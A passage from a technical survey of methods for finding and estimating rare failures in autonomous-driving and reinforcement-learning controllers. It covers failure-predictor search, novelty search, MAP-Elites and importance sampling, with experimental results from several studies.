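A team could reuse the networks that often here because the system only warns the driver. The car and the pedestrian move at constant speeds whatever the system does, so all three objectives depend only on geometry, and the same networks would work for every version of the software. For the same reason, the search looks for situations where a warning is badly needed, but does not favour those where the software tends to miss the pedestrian. It still found scenarios that manual testing had not, in which the system failed to detect a pedestrian in the most urgent zone or detected one just before the collision. If the system also braked in an emergency, the distances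 would depend on the software, and a new version could make the networks' predictions wrong.

### Indago: evolving scenarios on the predictor alone

Biagiola and Tonella's tool, Indago, runs almost the whole search outside the simulator. Like Uesato and colleagues, they use a failure predictor trained on the agent's own training record. The predicted probability of failure is the fitness. A population of scenarios evolves for a few seconds without simulation, and the agent then runs only the scenario with the highest prediction. The search starts again for the next test.

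They tested three agents trained by reinforcement learning:

- A parking agent has to reach a given space among 20. A scenario sets the target, the occupied spaces, and the car's position and heading. The agent fails if it collides or runs out of time.
- A driving agent has to follow a track without leaving the road. A scenario is a list of 12 commands, such as "left bend", each with a value.
- A simulated humanoid has to walk without falling. A scenario sets 47 starting positions and speeds of its joints.

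Indago can start its search from random scenarios or from failures recorded during training, excluding those from the first 30% of training. Even if the trained agent can handle a scenario it once failed, it may fail again when the scenario changes slightly. In the paper's example, the agent has learned to park from a certain position but may fail if the car starts facing the opposite way.

Mutation can also be random or directed. For directed mutation, Indago calculates how much each number in the scenario affects the predicted probability of failure. It then changes the most influential number in the direction that raises that probability.

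Each method generated 100 scenarios per agent, with 5 seconds of computing time per scenario for parking and the humanoid and 30 seconds for driving. The table shows how many of the 100 caused a failure, averaged over ten repetitions. All the searches in the table use directed mutation. Hill climbing is a simpler search that mutates one scenario several times, moves to the best result and repeats.

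| Method | Parking | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scenarios | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Random scenarios ranked by the predictor | 13 | 5 | 1 |
| Genetic algorithm from random scenarios | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Genetic algorithm from training failures | 27 | 42 | 4 |
| Hill climbing from training failures | 13 | 11 | 3 |
| Training failures replayed unchanged | 31 | 13 | 1 |

Evolution from random scenarios found no more failures than ranking, so the gain came from starting with recorded failures. In the parking task, replaying those failures unchanged found more failures than evolving them. In the driving task, the genetic algorithm found 42 failures and replay found 13, so evolving the scenarios made the tracks harder for the agent. Directed mutation was important to this result. With random mutation and the same starting scenarios, the genetic algorithm found 22 failures in driving and 11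 in parking.

Biagiola and Tonella attribute ranking's comparatively good results in parking to the ease of generating valid scenes at random, which gives the predictor many to choose from. In driving, a valid track must not cross itself or turn too sharply, so modifying a valid track is more efficient than generating new ones.

The predictors were poor by ordinary standards. On held-out data, only 24% of the predicted parking failures and 25% of the predicted driving failures were real, and the predictors missed more than 80% of the real failures. A search can still use such a predictor if the scenarios it scores higher tend to be harder.

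The number of scenarios understates the simulation needed. The driving and humanoid simulators vary from run to run, so the researchers ran each scenario ten times and counted it as a failure only if the agent failed in more than half the runs. A hundred scenarios took 1,000 runs, and a track that caused a crash one time in three was not counted as a failure.

When Biagiola and Tonella resumed training on the failing scenarios, the agents learned to complete all of them. The failures therefore came from faults that the developers could correct, unlike the unavoidable collisions at the pedestrian crossing.

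### Forty-two failures with much the same behaviour

Biagiola and Tonella clustered the failing scenarios and the paths the agents took, then calculated how evenly each method's failures were spread over the clusters. This measure, called entropy, is 0% when all failures are in one cluster and 100% when every cluster has the same number of failures.

| Method | Parking: scenarios | Parking: behaviour | Driving: scenarios | Driving: behaviour |
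|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by the predictor | 0% | 23% | 55% | 38% |
| Genetic algorithm from training failures | 2% | 29% | 98% | 13% |
| Hill climbing from training failures | 93% | 59% | 84% | 87% |

The genetic algorithm's 42 driving failures happened on varied tracks, but the car behaved in nearly the same way on most of them. The measured entropy of its behaviour was 13%, lower than the 16% that a 41-to-1 split between two kinds of behaviour would give. Hill climbing found only 11 failures, but they were much more varied, so Biagiola and Tonella recommend it.

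The difference probably comes from crossover and selection. Hill climbing starts from a single recorded failure and stays fairly close to it, so different starting points lead to different results. A genetic algorithm mixes a population and keeps the scenarios with the highest predictions, so separate searches can end with similar scenarios. If no child gets a higher prediction than a recorded failure, the algorithm can also return that failure unchanged, as it did with most of the failures in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

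*The Pursuit of Diversity* used NSGA-II to reward diversity as well as predicted failure. In parking, it found 10 failures of 7 kinds, compared with 14.5 failures of 5 kinds for Indago's genetic algorithm.

### Changing the predictor

A predictor that learns only from passes and failures has few useful examples when the agent seldom failed in training. Biagiola and Tonella had this problem with the agents they trained in easier environments. Without the early part of the training record, only 17 failures remained for parking and 13 for driving. They therefore trained a predictor that estimates how close a run came to failure, so that it could also learn from near misses.

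Hill climbing from random scenarios found 10 driving failures with the graded predictor and 3 with the pass-or-fail one. For the humanoid, it found 12 and 3, and for parking, it found 3 with each predictor. The graded measure was the car's greatest distance from the centre of the track for driving, the height of the body for the humanoid, and the length of the run for parking. Run length is a poor guide because a run can be long just because the car started far from its space.

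In *Surrogate Reloaded*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Montero González (2025) replaced Indago's predictor with a Bayesian neural network. This kind of network learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value, which should make it less likely to overfit when failures are few. On the parking agent, the genetic algorithm found an average of 19.1 failures in 50 tests with the new predictor and 15.0 with the old one. The failures found with the new predictor also covered 76% of the behaviour clusters, compared with 43% for the old one. The new predictor missed more of the real failures in the test data, but a larger share of its predicted failures were real.

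The improvement depended on choosing the right network. Montero González ran the search three times with each of ten networks and selected the one that found the most failures. The ten averaged 12 failures, and eight of them found fewer than the old predictor's 15. The selected network still found more failures than the old predictor in 50 further repetitions, so it seems better for this agent, but the experiment gives little reason to expect that Bayesian networks in general would be.

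### Flat fitness and neglected regions

If each run returns only pass or fail, the search has to choose among safe scenarios at random until it finds the first crash. A learned predictor can help because it can give those scenarios different scores, even when it was trained only on passes and failures.

Even with a good fitness function, the population can settle in one part of the scenario space and miss worse failures elsewhere. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues warn that this becomes more likely as the number of parameters grows. Their emergency-braking scenarios have nine parameters, including weather and road shape, and each run takes 1.2 minutes. During the search, they repeatedly train a decision tree, which uses a series of yes-or-no questions about the parameters to separate critical scenarios from the rest. They then focus the next generations on the regions of the tree that contain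 most of the critical scenarios.

Evolutionary search found 78% more distinct critical scenarios with the trees than without them. Three engineers also said the descriptions of critical regions helped them debug the system and identify hardware changes. But a tree can describe only regions the search has already sampled, so it may steer later generations away from a failure that no earlier generation came near.

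Full driving software adds many more parameters. Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Critical Scenarios for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, describe two testers, MOSAT and AV-Fuzzer, that use genetic algorithms to evolve the manoeuvres of surrounding vehicles. They argue that such searches scale poorly and neglect pedestrians, weather and road structure. Their own method uses reinforcement learning and caused 30% to 115% more collisions than an earlier reinforcement-learning method, so the comparison does not test their criticism of genetic algorithms.

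### A fitness that ignores how often scenarios occur

None of the fitness measures in these experiments includes the base distribution. In the emergency-braking example, a collision would get the same fitness whether its combination of speeds and distance occurred once in a thousand drives or once in ten million. Indago's validity rules exclude impossible scenarios, such as a parked car in the target space, but treat all valid ones alike. A population that evolves towards greater danger may therefore end up with combinations that hardly ever occur.

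A tester can add likelihood as an objective in NSGA-II. The search then returns scenarios ranging from common near misses to rare crashes, and an engineer can decide which deserve attention. But it also keeps the most ordinary drives, even if they are safe, because no other scenario is as likely. The tester can avoid this by ranking every collision above every safe run and comparing likelihoods only among the collisions.

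Even then, the tester can't use importance weights to turn the results into a failure rate. Calculating the weights requires the probability that the search would produce each scenario. That probability depends on all the earlier selections, crossovers and mutations, and is usually impractical to calculate.

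## Novelty search: finding failures that differ from one another

A search that rewards danger tends to return to the first danger it finds. In Biagiola and Tonella's driving task, the genetic algorithm produced 42 failing tracks, and the car behaved in much the same way on most of them. *Novelty search* instead rewards each run for differing from earlier ones. The idea comes from Lehman and Stanley's *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008), and their longer paper, *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), gives the algorithm. Lehman and Stanley evolved controllers for simulated robots, but a tester can evolve scenarios the same way, keeping the genetic algorithm's crossover and mutation and changing only the score.

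### Scoring a run by its distance from earlier runs

The tester first chooses a few behaviour features, which are numbers that describe what happened in a run. An archive stores the features of runs that were unusual when the search found them. The novelty score of a run x is its average distance from the k most similar runs:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)],

where μ₁ to μₖ are its nearest neighbours in the archive and the current population, and dist is whatever measure of difference the tester has chosen. Each generation has four steps:

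1. Run every scenario in the population and record its features.
2. Calculate the novelty scores.
3. Add any run that scores above a set threshold to the archive.
4. Breed the next generation from the scenarios with the highest scores.

The tester also has to check each run for failure, because the score doesn't show it.

In this invented example, k is 2 and the features are the car's closest distance to another road user and its speed at that moment. The archive holds four runs: A (1 m, 2 m/s), B (2 m, 2 m/s), C (2 m, 3 m/s) and D (10 m, 12 m/s). A difference of 1 m counts as much as a difference of 1 m/s, and for simplicity the score ignores the current population.

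| New run | Features | Distance to A | To B | To C | To D | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow collision | 0 m, 2 m/s | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 14.1 | 1.5 |
| Fast near miss | 2 m, 8 m/s | 6.1 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 8.9 | 5.5 |
| Slow, wide pass | 14 m, 3 m/s | 13.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 9.8 | 10.9 |

The wide pass gets the highest score although it is the safest of the three. The collision gets the lowest score because the archive already contains two slow near misses that resemble it. If the threshold is 5, the near miss and the wide pass both enter the archive. An identical wide pass would then score 4.9, so the search is less likely to produce another.

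The scores also depend on the units. With speed in kilometres per hour, the near miss scores 17.2 and the wide pass 12.3, so the search would rank the near miss higher. A tester therefore has to decide how much weight to give each feature.

Lehman and Stanley argue that a search with no goal need not wander for ever, because there are far fewer behaviours than candidates. For example, thousands of combinations of speed and gap might all end with a car stopped three metres behind another. The archive also records behaviours the search has already found, which makes the search less likely to return to them.

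### When higher fitness leads away from the failure

Lehman and Stanley developed the method to deal with *deception*, where pursuing higher fitness leads a search away from its goal. They evolved neural networks to steer a robot through a maze in a fixed time. Fitness measured how close the robot ended to the goal, and the maze had dead ends that led towards it. A robot at the start of the correct route could score worse than one in a dead end, because the correct route first led away from the goal. Evolution based on fitness then discards the robots that are making progress. Novelty search soon stops rewarding the dead end because other robots have already ended there.

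In maze experiments, novelty search produced robots that reached the goal in significantly fewer evaluations than fitness-based search did. It also produced two-legged robots that walked significantly farther than those from fitness-based search. But the mazes were designed to be deceptive, so the maze result doesn't show how often driving tests are deceptive.

A driving test can be deceptive if the controller's fault lies near the conditions that look safest. Suppose a car approaches a stationary lorry, and the tester varies the distance at which the lorry comes into view, from 40 to 120 metres. At 40 metres, the car brakes hard and stops 1 metre short. At 80 metres, it stops 5 metres short. Beyond 100 metres, a fault makes the software misclassify the lorry as roadside clutter, and the car hits it. A search that starts at 80 metres and minimises the gap between car and lorry will move towards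 40 metres, away from the fault. Novelty search also rewards stopping with more room, so it may try longer distances too.

### A throttle controller on a one-fifth-scale car

Langford, Simon and colleagues (2019), in *Applying evolution and novelty search to enhance the resilience of autonomous systems*, used novelty search to find difficult conditions for a vehicle and ordinary evolution to improve its controller. Langford's doctoral thesis, *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2022), gives the details and figures. The vehicle was a simulated EvoRally, a one-fifth-scale self-driving car. Its controller adjusts the throttle to match a target speed, using four constants that set how it responds to the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change.

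Each scenario was a 60-second sequence of target speeds up to 10 metres per second. The safety metric was the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the target and actual speeds. There was no other traffic, so a "failure" here means following the target speed badly.

The novelty search, called Enki, looked for sequences that produced different speed errors with the default constants. Over 1,250 sequences, the mean squared error averaged 2.430, compared with 1.047 for 1,250 random sequences. In terms of speed, that is a typical error of about 1.6 metres per second instead of 1.0. (One sentence in the thesis describes Enki's errors as lower, but its figures and argument show that they were higher.)

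The choice of feature probably explains much of this result. The error can't be negative, and random sequences already produce plenty of small errors, so most of the unexplored values are large. Rewarding novelty therefore also rewarded poor performance. A search that maximised the error might have found even worse sequences, but the experiment didn't test this.

Langford then tested three sets of constants on 2,489 sequences that Enki had generated against the default controller.

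| Constants | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Default | 2.672 |
| Evolved on one ordinary sequence | 2.250 |
| Evolved on that sequence and Enki's five most unusual ones | 2.148 |

Evolving the constants on one sequence cut the error by 16%, and adding the five unusual sequences cut it by less than 5% more. That gain may not be due to novelty, because the experiment was a single trial and didn't include a controller evolved on five additional random sequences for comparison. Much of the remaining error may be impossible to remove by changing the constants. Langford found that the evolved controller still followed falling target speeds poorly when it couldn't use the brakes.

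### Sixteen kinds of failure in Apollo

*BehAVExplor* (Cheng, Zhou and Xie, 2023) tested a much larger system, Baidu's open-source driving software Apollo. Apollo received correct information about its surroundings, so the experiment mainly tested how it predicted traffic, planned and steered. Each scenario set the routes, positions and speeds of the other vehicles. A run counted as a violation if the car hit a vehicle, touched a line it must not cross or ended more than a metre from its destination.

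The tool BehAVExplor divides each run into overlapping one-second windows and calculates statistics for each window, such as the average speed and how much it varied. It sorts the windows into ten clusters, so each run becomes a sequence of cluster labels. To compare two runs, it counts the positions where the labels differ, adds the difference in length, and divides by the length of the longer run. For example, the runs AABC and ADDCC differ in two of their first four positions and by one in length, so their distance is 3/5.

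The tool combines novelty with fitness by keeping a safe scenario for further mutation if its nearest neighbour is more than 0.4 away or if it came closer to a violation than its parent did. It selects a parent more often when its offspring fail or come closer to failing, and less often the more it has used that parent. It applies larger mutations to parents that produce few violations, which send other vehicles along new routes.

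The team tried four situations: going straight and turning left at a junction without traffic lights, and following a lane and changing lanes on a four-lane road. They repeated each 12-hour search five times. They sorted the violations into kinds by hand, according to how the car behaved and why it failed. The table gives averages over the four situations. Like AV-Fuzzer, SAMOTA evolves scenarios, but it also uses surrogate models.

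| Method | Violations per search | Kinds of violation per search |
|---|---|---|
| Random mutation | 32 | 5.1 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 39 | 5.4 |
| SAMOTA | 23 | 3.5 |
| BehAVExplor | 61 | 7.2 |
| BehAVExplor without the behaviour measure | 70 | 4.5 |

(One total in the paper is too high by ten. With the correct total, BehAVExplor found 55% more violations than AV-Fuzzer, instead of the reported 62%.)

Across all the searches, BehAVExplor found 16 kinds of violation, AV-Fuzzer 12, random mutation 10 and SAMOTA 8. The surrogate models didn't help SAMOTA here, perhaps because it spent almost half of each search on work outside the simulator, including training them. Two of the four kinds that only BehAVExplor found were collisions. In one, the car stopped for an approaching vehicle during a left turn, then set off again and hit it. In the other, it changed lanes without slowing down for a vehicle close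 by in the new lane.

The last row of the table is the clearest evidence for rewarding variety. Without the behaviour measure, the search found more than twice as many violations as random mutation, but fewer kinds of violation in each of the four situations.

Cheng and colleagues also report a weak negative correlation between fitness and behavioural distance. They define fitness so that a lower value means a run closer to a violation. Unless they reversed the sign for this calculation, the correlation means that unusual runs came slightly closer to failing, yet they take it as evidence that variety and danger conflict.

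Most of the violations were also fairly mild. In 64% of them, the car failed to reach its destination, for example because it stayed behind a slow vehicle instead of overtaking. BehAVExplor had a smaller lead in collisions, the failures that matter most. It found an average of 8.7 per search, compared with 6.7 for AV-Fuzzer and 5.6 for random mutation.

### Two hundred failures, twelve patterns

*Dynasto* (2026) confirms that counts of failures can greatly overstate their variety. It uses reinforcement learning to control the traffic during a run and also searches over the starting conditions. It found roughly 200 failures after removing duplicates, but clustering reduced them to about 12 patterns for each driving system. Adding the search over starting conditions increased the number of patterns by about 22%. A genetic algorithm found slightly more patterns than a random search over the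 same conditions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A more accurate failure predictor can reduce the variety of failures found. Xu and colleagues, whose genetic algorithm mostly returned copies of logged crashes on the driving task, found that less accurate predictors led to more clusters of behaviour. They suggest that noisier predictions help the search move away from groups of known failures, where an accurate predictor keeps giving high scores.

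### MAP-Elites: the best scenario in each cell

Another way to get variety is to divide the possible behaviours into a grid and look for the most dangerous scenario in each cell. Mouret and Clune introduced this method, MAP-Elites, in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). They call it an *illumination algorithm* because it shows the best result available in every part of the grid. For a driving test, it works like this:

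1. Choose the features and divide each into ranges, which creates the cells.
2. Run some random scenarios and put each in the cell that matches its features. If two share a cell, keep the more dangerous one.
3. Pick a stored scenario at random, mutate it and run the result.
4. Store the new scenario if its cell is empty or if it is more dangerous than the one there. Otherwise, discard it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the runs are used up.

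Suppose the features are the car's speed and the direction from which another vehicle approaches. A fast run that comes within 2 metres of a vehicle approaching from the side replaces a fast run that came within 5 metres of one. A slow run that comes within half a metre of a vehicle ahead is more dangerous than either, but the search discards it if the cell for slow runs with a vehicle ahead already holds a collision. The search compares scenarios only with others in the same cell, so one easy type of collision can't fill the population.

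*Two is Better Than One* (2023) uses DeepHyperion, a tool of this kind, to test driving models. For each cell of the grid, DeepHyperion keeps the test on which the model performs worst. The researchers combine the maps from several searches to cover more of the grid. Both approaches also have some support from other kinds of software testing. According to *Searching for test data with feature diversity* (2017), Marculescu and colleagues found that novelty search and MAP-Elites produced more diverse tests than an evolutionary algorithm with an ordinary objective.

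But the number of cells grows quickly with each added feature. Two features with ten ranges each give 100 cells, and a third raises that to 1,000. Filling every cell would take at least 1,000 runs, and finding a dangerous scenario for each would take many more. *CORTEX-AVD* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) lists high computing demands as a limitation of using MAP-Elites for rare driving scenarios.

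Surrogate-assisted illumination (SAIL) was designed to reduce the number of evaluations MAP-Elites needs. *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017) describes it as a method for exploring engineering designs. SAIL uses MAP-Elites on a surrogate's predictions, runs the true evaluation on some of the resulting designs, and refits the surrogate. *Hierarchical Surrogate Modeling for Illumination Algorithms* (2017) explains that the surrogate is a Gaussian process and that SAIL scores designs with an upper confidence bound. A tester looking for small distances would use the lower bound instead. The fixed grid makes it easy to spread the new evaluations across many cells.

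None of the driving experiments described here measures how many runs SAIL would save. The saving may also be harder to achieve for driving than for design. A program can calculate the size or shape of a design, and so place it in the right cell, without testing it. It can do the same with features of a driving scenario such as the curvature of the road. But it can't calculate how fast the car will be going at its closest approach until the run is over, so the surrogate has to predict the cell as well as the danger, and a wrong prediction of either can waste a run.

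### Can novelty search find rare failures?

The novelty score does not include a scenario's probability or danger. Novelty search can still find rare failures if the chosen features distinguish the behaviour in them from ordinary driving. Suppose the features divide all runs into 100 cells and a controller fails in 1 of every 100,000 random runs. If the search spread its runs evenly over the cells, the fraction that failed would depend on which cells contain the failures, as the table shows.

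| Where the failures are | Random runs that fail | Evenly spread runs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| They fill an entire cell | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| They make up 1% of the runs in an unusual cell | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| They are hidden in a cell that contains 20% of random runs | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000,000 |

In the first case, novelty search is up to 1,000 times better than random testing. In the last, it is 20 times worse, because it directs runs away from ordinary behaviour. This could happen if the features are distance and speed, and the car sometimes runs a red light when nobody is near. Those features would not distinguish the violation from a legal crossing.

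The first two cases also require that the search can reach the unusual cell. Lehman and Stanley point out that there is no way to know in advance how to reach an unexplored behaviour. The search has to get there by changing scenarios it already has. If the failure needs one exact combination of speeds and positions, and near misses of that combination look ordinary, nothing guides the search towards it.

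The choice of features can greatly affect how many kinds of failure a search finds. At the junction where the car goes straight, Cheng and colleagues' tool found 5 kinds of violation when they described behaviour at single moments, 10 when they used one-second windows, and 8 when they used windows of one and a half seconds. A single moment can show that the car is turning, but not that it is turning more and more sharply.

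Novelty search can also use up its runs on irrelevant features. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) warns that evolution first explores the features that are easiest to change, even if they have nothing to do with the task. For example, if one feature is the distance a car travels, a search can keep finding new values by changing the speed of the other traffic.

The experiments with vehicles provide little evidence about rare failures. Apollo failed often, with about 32 violations in each 12-hour search by random mutation. If each run took 30 seconds, that would be about 1 run in 43. Langford's experiment measured an average error, so it gives no failure rate. These studies support the claim that novelty search can increase the variety of failures found, but whether it helps find a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs has not been tested.

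### Spending a small budget

Searching for novelty alone makes sense when a tester has no useful measure of danger, or has reason to think the measure is deceptive. The features should then be few and closely related to the ways the car might fail. *Multi-criteria Evolution of Neural Network Topologies* (2018) questions whether the benefits of novelty search generalise, because the method takes almost no account of performance. In driving tests, such a search may therefore use most of its runs finding new ways to drive safely.

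When there is a reasonable measure of danger, combining it with novelty is usually better. The swarm-robotics study combined fitness and novelty in two ways. One was a weighted sum of the two. The other rewarded novelty only in candidates whose fitness exceeded a minimum, which rose as the search progressed.

Both would change the choice in the example with the four archived runs. Suppose the danger score falls from 1 for a collision to 0 at a distance of 14 metres, and we divide each novelty score by the highest of the three.

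| New run | Novelty | Danger | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow collision | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Fast near miss | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Slow, wide pass | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |

With equal weights, the search breeds from the fast near miss, which is both dangerous and unlike the slow near misses in the archive. A rule that ignored every run with a closest distance above 5 metres would also select the fast near miss. The right weight depends on how many different faults the tester needs. A search that rewards variety can find more kinds of failure but fewer failures in total, as the parking results in *The Pursuit of Diversity* also showed.

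A tester who needs only one collision to show that a release is unfit doesn't need variety, so neither novelty search nor a combination is a good choice. A good failure predictor may find a crash in a handful of runs. Novelty also helps little when the budget is very small. Langford's search ran about 2,500 sequences, and the searches on Apollo lasted 12 hours each. With only 50 runs, the archive is nearly empty, so almost every run looks new and the search does little more than random testing.

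If simulation takes little compute but engineers have limited time to examine the results, they can run an ordinary search and cluster the failures afterwards, as *Dynasto* does. They would then look at 12 patterns instead of 200 failures. But clustering can't add kinds of failure that the search missed, so it is a poor substitute for novelty search when the ordinary search keeps finding the same fault.

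## Importance sampling: estimating how often a car crashes on a simulated highway

A search for varied failures shows what kinds of fault a controller has, but not how often those faults would cause a crash on the road. A company deciding whether to release the software also needs the failure rate.

Plain Monte Carlo has the same sampling error as the candidate set in AK-MCS, so estimating the failure probability p with a relative error of ε takes about 1/(pε²) runs. For an error of 10%, that is 100/p runs, a hundred times as many as a first failure takes on average. The tester has to see about 100 failures because a count of 100 typically varies by about 10 from one repeat to the next. For a controller that fails once in 100,000 runs, the estimate takes nine and a half years on one machine at 30 seconds per run.

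Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by drawing dangerous scenarios more often and weighting the results to correct for this. If each scenario either always fails or never fails, the square-root rule of Uesato and colleagues reduces to sampling only the failing scenarios, in proportion to how often they occur. Every failing scenario then has a weight of p, the true failure rate, so a single run would be enough to find it. But to build this sampler, the tester would already have to know which scenarios fail. Practical methods instead start from the base distribution and approach the ideal sampler in stages.

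### Refitting the sampler to the most dangerous runs

Rubinstein's *cross-entropy method* works as follows:

1. Draw scenarios from the current sampling distribution, starting with the base distribution, and run them.
2. Keep the most dangerous fraction ρ, often between 1% and 20%. If more than that fraction failed, keep all the failures.
3. Give each kept scenario its importance weight, p(x)/q(x), where q is the density of the current sampling distribution. Refit the sampling distribution to the weighted scenarios.
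4. Repeat until the sampler often produces failures.
5. Draw a fresh set of scenarios from the final distribution, run them, and add up the weights of the failures. Divide by the number of runs to get the failure rate.

The weights in step 3 keep the sampler close to plausible scenarios. Without them, each round would move it towards more dangerous scenarios, however improbable they were.

Suppose that only one thing varies, how hard the car ahead brakes. It follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the controller crashes whenever the value exceeds 4, which happens once in 31,600 runs. The sampler is also a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, but its mean can move. With ρ = 10% and plenty of runs in each round, the method proceeds like this:

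| Round | Mean of the sampler | Keep runs with braking above | Runs that crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 0.003% |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.04 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4 | 25% |
| Final estimate | 4.23 | – | 59% |

The final sampler reaches an error of 10% in 450 runs, while plain Monte Carlo needs 3.2 million. Even if each of the three earlier rounds takes 1,000 runs, the total is about 900 times smaller than with plain Monte Carlo.

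### Six cars on Interstate 80

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) found much smaller savings in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, when they applied the method to a simulated two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California with five other cars around the car under test. They tested two neural-network controllers, one that relies mainly on lidar (laser distance measurements) and one that also uses camera images.

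| What varies | Base distribution |
|---|---|
| Starting position of each car | 80 to 120 m along the road |
| Distance from the centre of the lane | up to 0.25 m to either side |
| Heading | up to 3.6° to either side |
| Starting speed | 10 to 20 m/s |
| Driving style of the other cars | 404 weights of a neural network |

Values in the middle of the first four ranges are the most common. A scenario consists of 428 numbers, four for each of six cars plus the 404 weights.

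The team learned the driving styles from public recordings of highway traffic, using generative adversarial imitation learning. In this method, one network drives and another is trained to distinguish its driving from that of the recorded humans. The driving network gets a higher reward when the other classifies its driving as human. The team trained several such drivers and fitted a normal distribution to the weights of their last layer, so that each scenario could draw a new, roughly human style. The sampler can therefore make the other drivers more aggressive as well as change where they start.

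The safety metric was the shortest time to collision during the run, and a run counted as dangerous if this fell below a threshold of a fraction of a second. For the lidar controller, the team refitted the sampler 100 times, with 5,000 runs each time and ρ = 1%. The final sampler boxed in the car under test and made the cars behind it 20% faster. It produced 3 to 10 times as many dangerous runs as random sampling, and up to 18 times as many for the camera controller. The team summarises the gain as 2 to 20 times.

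A sampler that produces ten times as many dangerous runs doesn't cut the number of runs needed for an equally precise estimate by a factor of ten, because the runs have unequal weights. The table shows the estimated number of dangerous runs per million for the lidar controller, with standard errors. The last column, the squared ratio of the standard errors for 100,000 runs, gives the number of random runs that each guided run replaces.

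| Threshold | 1.3 million random runs | 100,000 random runs | 100,000 guided runs | Random runs replaced by one guided run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 12 ± 3 | 20 ± 14 | 20 ± 9 | 2.5 |
| 0.15 s | 81 ± 8 | 100 ± 32 | 66 ± 15 | 4.4 |
| 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1.5 |
| 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 | 0.9 |

The method helps most with the rarer events, although the figure of 2.5 is very rough because the 100,000 random runs included only two events. O'Kelly and colleagues report that the method reduced variance by a factor of 2 to 16, depending on the threshold. Neither comparison includes the 500,000 runs used for refitting. With those, the method used 600,000 runs, so it saved simulation only if each guided run in the final estimate replaced more than six random ones. The camera controller was a better case because refitting took only 20,000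 runs, compared with 50,000 for the estimate.

### Why hundreds of parameters make the weights unstable

If the sampler draws each parameter independently, a scenario's weight is the product of one ratio per parameter, so small errors in the ratios multiply. Refitting the sampler to the most dangerous 1% of 5,000 runs uses only 50 runs. A parameter's average over 50 runs differs by chance from its true mean by about 0.14 standard deviations, even if the parameter has nothing to do with crashes, and refitting shifts the sampler by that amount.

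One such shift makes the weights slightly uneven, so the tester needs about 2% more runs for the same precision. The tester needs 1.6 times as many runs with 24 shifted parameters, 7 times as many with 100, and 3,200 times as many with 404. The estimate then depends on a few runs with very large weights and varies greatly between repeats.

O'Kelly and colleagues prevented this by restricting the sampler. It could move the mean of each network weight by at most 0.01 and could not make the distributions of positions and speeds too narrow. These limits also kept the simulated drivers' behavior reasonably human, but they stopped the sampler from concentrating on failures as closely as in the braking example.

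### Multilevel splitting: ten steps to one in a million

*Multilevel splitting* avoids importance weights by dividing a rare event into a series of common ones. Suppose that a quarter of all runs come within 20 metres of another road user, a quarter of those come within 12 metres, and so on. After ten such steps, the probability is 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million. Each factor of 0.25 is easy to estimate, provided the tester can generate enough scenarios that have already passed the previous step. The adaptive version does this as follows:

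1. Draw 1,000 scenarios from the base distribution and run them.
2. Set the next level at the distance that the most dangerous 250 reach.
3. Discard the other 750 and replace them with copies of the 250.
4. Change each copy slightly, several times over. Reject any change that takes the scenario back across the level. If a change makes the scenario half as likely under the base distribution, accept it only half the time.
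5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches failure, then multiply the fractions.

Step 4 is a form of *Markov chain Monte Carlo*. If the copies move far enough, they become a fair sample of the base distribution beyond the current level, so they need no weights. But each attempted change requires a simulation run.

Each factor in this example has a relative variance of 0.75/(0.25 × 1,000) = 0.003. The ten variances add up to 0.03, for an error of about 17%. With ten changes per copy, the search takes about 76,000 runs, compared with 35 million for plain Monte Carlo. This comparison optimistically assumes that ten changes make the copies independent of their originals.

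In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) used splitting to test OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system then installed in more than 4,500 cars. Its programs normally run in real time on special hardware, so the team first had to make them run in step with the simulator. They estimated one failure per 1,250 miles of highway driving, using about a hundredth of the simulations that plain Monte Carlo would need. The estimate depends on their traffic model and definition of failure, so it is not OpenPilot's accident rate on real roads.

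### Softer levels, gradients and a warped space

A sharp level treats a scenario that just misses it the same as one that misses by a hundred metres. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replace the level with a gradual penalty. At each stage, the method samples scenario x in proportion to

p(x) · exp(−β · max(f(x) − γ, 0)),

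where f is the safety metric, γ is the failure threshold, and β rises from zero. If failure means a distance of zero and β is 1 per metre, a scenario that misses by 1 metre keeps 37% of its original density and one that misses by 5 metres keeps 0.7%. When β reaches 5, the scenario that misses by 1 metre also keeps only 0.7%.

Because the penalty changes smoothly, the method can use the *gradient* of the safety metric, which shows how a small change in each parameter affects the metric. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses gradients to move a scenario like a ball rolling over a landscape, where likely and dangerous scenarios lie in the valleys. A larger β gives danger more weight.

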